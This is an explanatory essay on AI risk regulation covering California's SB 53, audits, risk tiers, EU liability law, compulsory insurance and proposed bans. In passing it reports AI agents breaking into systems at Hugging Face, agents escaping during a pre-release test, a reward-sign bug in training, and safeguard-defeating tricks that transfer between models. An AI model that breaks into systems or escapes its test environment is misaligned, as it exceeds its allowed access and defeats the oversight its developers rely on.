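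None of this is law yet, as Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. He supports the plan, and the incoming governor has promised to pursue it. According to Moses, new California laws usually take effect the following January, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to act sooner or the state finds another route, such as an executive order.

### Candour and publicity

Even a well-staffed regulator would face conflicts between the models. For example, staff may be less candid about risks if the public will read their work, which Kaminski calls a "chilling effect".

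Tiered disclosure eases this by giving each audience a different amount of information. Staff keep the full record, the regulator sees the sensitive parts in confidence, and the public gets a summary. SB 53 works roughly this way, and Kaminski sees the Algorithmic Accountability Act as a similar compromise.

The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the regulator to read what it receives and act on it. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined details of incidents. But the law covers so few companies that readers could often guess who was involved. If officials remove enough detail to prevent guessing, readers may not learn much from the report.

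Another solution is to protect employees who tell the state what their company's documents leave out. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who files one.

These special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. "Illusion" is a little strong because other employees keep their ordinary legal protection when they report a violation. But a salesman who learns that a customer is using the model to plan attacks may have no violation by the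 developer to report. Covering all employees would help him, though officials would have to investigate more mistaken or malicious complaints. Managers might also show test results to fewer people.

### Comment periods and constant updates

Public comment takes weeks, which makes it hard to fit into continuous risk management. If a vendor updates its hiring tool every month and each update needs a 45-day comment period, a year's updates require 540 days of comment. Kaminski says that constant public accountability would be extremely costly, if possible at all, and that most attempts therefore combine public input at the start with later checks by regulators or outside experts.

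For the hiring tool, a city could take public comments every two years on which groups the vendor must test and how large a gap between them is acceptable. An independent auditor could then check each update against the resulting requirements. Applicants would have a say in these choices, which engineers can't settle, and the vendor could still fix faults without waiting for the next round of comments.

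However, the public's answers will go out of date if employers start using the tool for jobs that nobody discussed. Somebody also has to pay for the auditor. Yearly audits like those in Illinois are too infrequent to catch a three-day incident like the one at Hugging Face.

Auditors may also find a problem but be unable to act on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), which quotes her, adds that a paper she co-wrote warns of capture. It also notes that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly concern catastrophes, so auditors might never look at civil rights. For the audit to have any effect, the city would need a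 rule requiring the vendor to fix or withdraw any update that fails.

### Tiers and cost-benefit analysis

A regulator who uses risk tiers can reach a different answer from an economist. Suppose exam-scoring software is in the high-risk tier, and its duties cost the vendor €300,000 a year but prevent only €50,000 worth of wrong grades. An economist would drop the duties, but the regulator would keep them because of the software's tier. A €1 million improvement to shop chatbots might prevent €5 million worth of bad advice about refunds, but the chatbots are in a low tier, so the law doesn't require the improvement. Kaminski also warns of "cliff effects", where a small difference between two products puts them in different tiers and subjects them to very different duties.

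The economist may be wrong, because the €50,000 depends on the price somebody put on losing a university place and leaves out things students may care about, such as whether a teacher read the essay.

One compromise is to use tiers to determine who has to produce evidence, then adjust the duties based on the evidence. The exam-software vendor could apply for lighter duties if an independent auditor confirmed that errors were rare and easy to appeal. The regulator could order a cheap improvement to low-tier products if complaints showed that it was worthwhile.

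This would make the tiers fairer but less predictable. The regulator would have to take staff away from inspections to examine the applications. Vendors would apply only when they expected to win. A company with 3,000 schools as customers could afford a €100,000 study to support its application. A start-up with ten schools probably couldn't, and would keep the heavier duties even if its software was just as safe.

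## Which harms and remedies does risk regulation leave out?

If exam-scoring software fails a student by mistake, risk regulation will usually do no more than improve the software for next year's students. She may already have lost her university place, and the regulation doesn't require the vendor to compensate her. This is true whether officials set numerical limits, publish assessments, sort systems into tiers, supervise management or issue licences. Kaminski calls such weaknesses "policy baggage" because lawmakers take them on when they adopt the regulatory tools.

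### Repairing before asking

Risk regulators usually ask what is wrong with a technology and how its maker could fix it. Kaminski calls this approach "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. For example, an auditor will ask whether a hiring tool ranks women too low, but not normally whether employers should use software to rank people at all.

Eaglin has written about the scores some American judges see at sentencing, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Engineers can try to make these scores equally accurate for black and white defendants. But a score reflects how other people with similar records behaved, and making it more accurate doesn't settle whether a judge should lengthen someone's sentence because of what those people did.

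Technical language can also hide that somebody made a choice. Another legal scholar, Wendy Wagner, calls this the "science charade". American officials used a conversion factor of one hundred to estimate from animal studies how much of a chemical people could safely eat. The figure looked scientific, but Kaminski treats it as a policy decision. An AI vendor makes the same sort of decision when it allows a five-point gap between men's and women's scores, and job applicants are unlikely to hear about it.

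The criticism applies to most AI laws, though not to every kind of risk regulation. An environmental impact statement for a highway, for example, has to consider not building it. Fixing a system may also be better than abandoning it. If an employer scraps its hiring tool, applicants go back to human recruiters, who may be more biased and whom nobody audits. But few AI laws require anyone to compare fixing a system with abandoning it.

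### A good total and a bad result

A regulator who adds up everyone's losses can approve a system that makes life much worse for a small group. Suppose 100,000 qualified people apply for jobs through the hiring tool in a year, and 1,500 of them are Indigenous. Human recruiters used to reject 10 per cent of each group by mistake. The tool makes fewer mistakes overall, but it assesses Indigenous applicants badly because its training data included hardly any Indigenous employees.

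| | Qualified applicants | Recruiters' wrongful rejections | The tool's wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous applicants | 1,500 | 150 (10%) | 600 (40%) |
| Everyone else | 98,500 | 9,850 (10%) | 5,910 (6%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 | 6,510 |

The tool looks like a success because mistakes fall by 35 per cent, but a qualified Indigenous applicant is now four times as likely to be wrongly rejected.

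Cost-benefit analysis gives the same favourable result. If each wrongful rejection costs an applicant $10,000, everyone else gains $39.4 million and Indigenous applicants lose $4.5 million. Economists often defend such results by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The gains here are easily large enough for that, but nobody is required to pay compensation.

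A single employer might never notice the higher error rate for Indigenous applicants. An employer with 1,000 qualified applicants would have about 15 Indigenous ones, and would wrongly reject six of them instead of one or two. New York's audit rules would let the employer leave out a group this small. A regulator with the vendor's data from every employer could see the pattern at once. Risk regulation can therefore deal with the problem if the law requires results for each group and limits the error rate for the worst-off group, but this protects only the groups that someone thought to count. Kaminski notes that risk analysts have typically taken the average white man as their standard person, and that people who bear a risk often find it hard to organise.

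### Rights as well as risks

European critics prefer to start from the individual's rights. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi argue that the AI Act protects human rights less well because it moves away from the rights-based approach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An applicant with a right against discrimination can object even if the tool has helped 98,500 other people. European courts allow governments to limit most rights for a good enough reason, so rights involve some weighing too. But whoever limits a right has to justify the limit, and even one person can demand that justification.

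The EU's data protection authorities called the absence of affected people from the 2021 draft of the AI Act a "blind spot". The final Act lets people complain to a regulator and gives them a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but not to compensation.

Vargas and De Gregorio (2026) find in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* that European digital laws already judge risk mainly by its effect on fundamental rights and democracy, whereas older laws on food or chemicals relied on scientific evidence of harm. They are more concerned with who judges the risk. A public agency makes the final judgement on medicines, but under the digital laws companies largely assess the risks to other people's rights themselves, and officials typically intervene only after something has gone wrong.

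Defenders of risk rules reply that a law can combine them with individual rights, as the GDPR does. Alongside its impact assessments, the GDPR lets a job applicant ask to see her data, contest a significant decision that software made alone, and claim compensation, including for distress. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An employer therefore can't count on avoiding the rule on automated decisions by having a recruiter approve the software's rejections.

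The AI Act leaves these rights in place, so Europe already combines them with risk regulation for hiring tools. The combination seems better than either alone. The applicant who gets a rejection email does not know that the tool fails 40 per cent of people like her, but she could learn this from a regulator's test and then use her rights.

### What lawsuits would add

None of the five texts Kaminski examined protects companies from lawsuits, but American regulation sometimes does. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during an operation. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that this approval blocked his claims under state law. Congress could, perhaps unintentionally, write an AI licensing law that blocks such claims too.

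Besides compensating people, lawsuits bring out facts. In 2010 Brooke Melton died when her Chevrolet Cobalt crashed in Georgia. Her parents sued, and an engineer working for their lawyer discovered that General Motors had changed the design of the car's ignition switch without changing the part number. In 2014 the company recalled about 2.6 million cars. Federal safety officials had twice considered complaints about these cars and decided against a formal investigation. But the Meltons' first settlement was confidential, which shows that a company can sometimes pay to keep such findings quiet.

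Kaminski worries that without a flow of cases, risk rules stay the same while the technology changes. Regulators can keep revising the rules, but each revision gives the industry another chance to influence them.

Proving causation is much harder with AI than with an ignition switch. Suppose criminals carried out 100 successful attacks on hospitals a year before a new frontier model appeared, and 150 a year afterwards. The model accounts for 50 of them, but no hospital can tell whether its own attack is among the 50. The probability for each is

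extra attacks ÷ all attacks = 50 ÷ 150 = 33 per cent.

American claimants usually have to show that their account is more likely than not to be true. If attacks on hospitals rose from 100 to 150, the probability that the developer caused any particular attack would be 33 per cent, so every hospital would lose and the developer would pay nothing for the 50 extra attacks. If attacks rose to 300, the probability would be 67 per cent, and the developer might have to pay for all 300, including the 100 that would have happened anyway. A court could instead award each hospital a third of its loss in the first case and two-thirds in the second, but few legal systems allow this in ordinary cases.

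Liability also fails when the defendant can't pay, as Shavell pointed out. No defendant could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and in the worst case no one would survive to bring a claim.

As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts could award punitive damages in smaller cases if the developer had risked something far worse. OpenAI's agents did limited damage at Hugging Face, for instance, but a judge might ask what else they could have broken into. The judge would then have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, with no better data than a regulator has.

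### Europe's unfinished liability law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make claims for harm caused by AI easier to prove. It would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that one parliamentary committee thought the law premature and unnecessary.

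In February 2025 the Commission said it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments. The announcement followed a speech in Paris by the American vice president, JD Vance, attacking European AI rules, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal was already in trouble. The withdrawal became official that October with the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

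The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, gives claimants a broader law. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, they need only show that the defect or the link is likely, and the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise.

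The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Risk regulation can therefore make a lawsuit easier, although the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems will be little help until they take effect.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. That leaves out many of the harms people associate with AI.

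| What happens | Could the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Faulty driving software injures a pedestrian | Yes |
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant | No, because a lost job isn't on the list |
| An AI agent loses a customer's savings | No, for the same reason |
| Attackers use a frontier model to shut down a hospital | The hospital couldn't, because only individuals can claim. An injured patient could try, but would have to show that the model was defective |
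| Agents escape during a test before release | Probably not, because the developer hasn't put them on the market |

Some of these victims may have claims under other laws, but a contract may decide who bears a financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. A developer also escapes liability under the directive if science at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, an obvious defence for frontier model developers.

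EU governments had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and some started late. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced in October and Spain as at an early stage. In early December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft. Britain is considering a similar change, and its Law Commission expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

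Italy has revived much of what the Commission dropped. A decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets people harmed by AI obtain evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation, and claim directly from the liable party's insurer, as Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* explains.

The summer's incidents also reopened the debate in Brussels. In October, Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) about the gaps left by the withdrawal, including who should answer for harm during testing. The centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree about bringing AI liability rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

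### Insurers as inspectors

Compulsory insurance could solve part of the problem of developers who can't pay for the damage they cause. Suppose a developer has assets of $5 billion, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that its model causes $50 billion of damage. The average damage is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its average loss is $50 million. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would save the developer only $25 million. If the law made the developer insure the full amount, a fair premium would be about $500 million. An insurer who could see that the safeguard worked would charge $250 million, so the developer would have good reason to buy the safeguard.

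If an insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it charges both the same premium, so developers save nothing by being careful. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers do enough to overcome it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which might gain from a favourable answer but didn't fund the research.

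Insurers can encourage care by making the customer pay the first part of any loss, inspecting the customer, requiring particular safety practices before providing cover, and refusing to pay after gross negligence. Because accidents cost insurers money, they may also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Trout cites sceptics who point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or that encouraged box-ticking and hiding information.

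Trout expects insurance to help least where risks are small or a product hurts its own buyers, because customers already punish the maker. It could help more where a rare catastrophe would hurt people other than the buyers. Companies may take too little care over such risks because they couldn't pay for the damage, expect a government rescue, or are too optimistic. Trout finds several of these problems in frontier AI, along with competition for customers that draws money away from safety.

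Ordinary insurers typically exclude catastrophes from their policies, so Trout doesn't expect the market to fix this on its own. The law would have to make a few major developers insure specifically against catastrophic risks. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. It would have no rivals to undercut, and its owners would pay for one another's accidents. The law would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover, because a developer that insures itself has no outside inspector. Trout thinks the arrangement would work best if the law also made a designated party liable without proof of fault.

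Premiums would be hard to set because an insurer's estimate of catastrophic risk would be as unreliable as anyone else's. The insurer, unlike most regulators, would at least be risking its own money on the estimate.

### The nuclear pool

American nuclear plants have had a scheme of this sort since 1957. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without more protection. In the Price-Anderson Act, Congress added government cover and capped the companies' liability. It later replaced the government cover with cover funded by the industry.

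Each large American nuclear plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to pay up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns, in yearly instalments. The insurance and these payments together come to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what more to do.

The cover applies even if a supplier made the faulty part, so victims don't have to work out which company to pursue. Every operator also has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. The cap is more controversial. The Fukushima accident has cost Japan well over $100 billion, and one like it in the United States would leave taxpayers or victims with most of the bill. Critics see the cap as a subsidy for taking risks. Supporters answer that a bankrupt operator couldn't have paid the difference,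 and that victims are better off with a guaranteed fund. There is little evidence, because the largest American accident, at Three Mile Island, cost the insurers only about $71 million.

A pool for AI would have far fewer members than the nuclear fund, so five developers would need to promise about $3 billion each to match it. They might also face claims at the same time, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

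The EU's revised directive on defective products removes the earlier financial caps on liability, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Victims can therefore claim their whole loss, but the directive doesn't guarantee that the company will be able to pay. Governments can choose whether to set up funds for victims of insolvent companies.

### Deciding not to build

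Insurance and liability make dangerous products more expensive to sell, but a company willing to pay can still sell them. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, want stricter controls on AI as a technology, from design and training onwards, as well as rules for particular uses. They argue that developers can't ensure customers will use a general-purpose system as intended, that officials can't police every use, and that separate laws for each danger would miss unforeseen ones.

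A coding mistake at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward in a training run, so the model learned to write sexually explicit text, which human reviewers had rated worst. The staff were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. No great harm followed, but a law that applied only to uses such as hiring or lending would not have covered the run.

Arbel and colleagues would require official approval to develop and deploy new AI systems, but they would not ban AI research. They consider some things suitable for an outright ban, including tools that mainly help people commit fraud, such as some voice-cloning services, and attempts to build AI that repeatedly improves itself or rewrites its own code. California's advisers would cap such self-improvement rather than ban it.

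The theoretical case rests on maximin, the rule that when nobody knows the probabilities, one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If unrestricted development could end in human extinction and strict control would at worst slow growth, maximin favours strict control. It would do so even if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion, which is why many people find the rule absurd in ordinary life. Its defenders apply it only to possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

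The obvious objection, which licensing also faces, is that forgone benefits are losses too, as when patients die while strict rules delay a cancer drug. Delaying AI might even have a catastrophic worst case, such as a pandemic that better AI would have stopped. Maximin would then no longer clearly favour control.

Arbel and colleagues answer that many of AI's benefits bring harms with them, as when better prediction reduces privacy, but this hardly applies to the cancer drug. They also say officials could relax the rules in an emergency. Critics can reply that nobody can build an advanced system in the middle of a pandemic. Arbel and colleagues concede that regulation might reduce preparedness somewhat, but they don't think a marginal gain against uncertain threats justifies leaving AI unregulated.

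The best argument for a ban is that humanity can speed up later if caution proves unnecessary, but can't undo its own extinction. A patient dying of cancer can't make up the lost time, however, so the length and breadth of a ban matter a great deal. A ban on AI that rewrites its own code would let medical researchers keep the models they have, while a halt to all training would prevent them from getting better ones.
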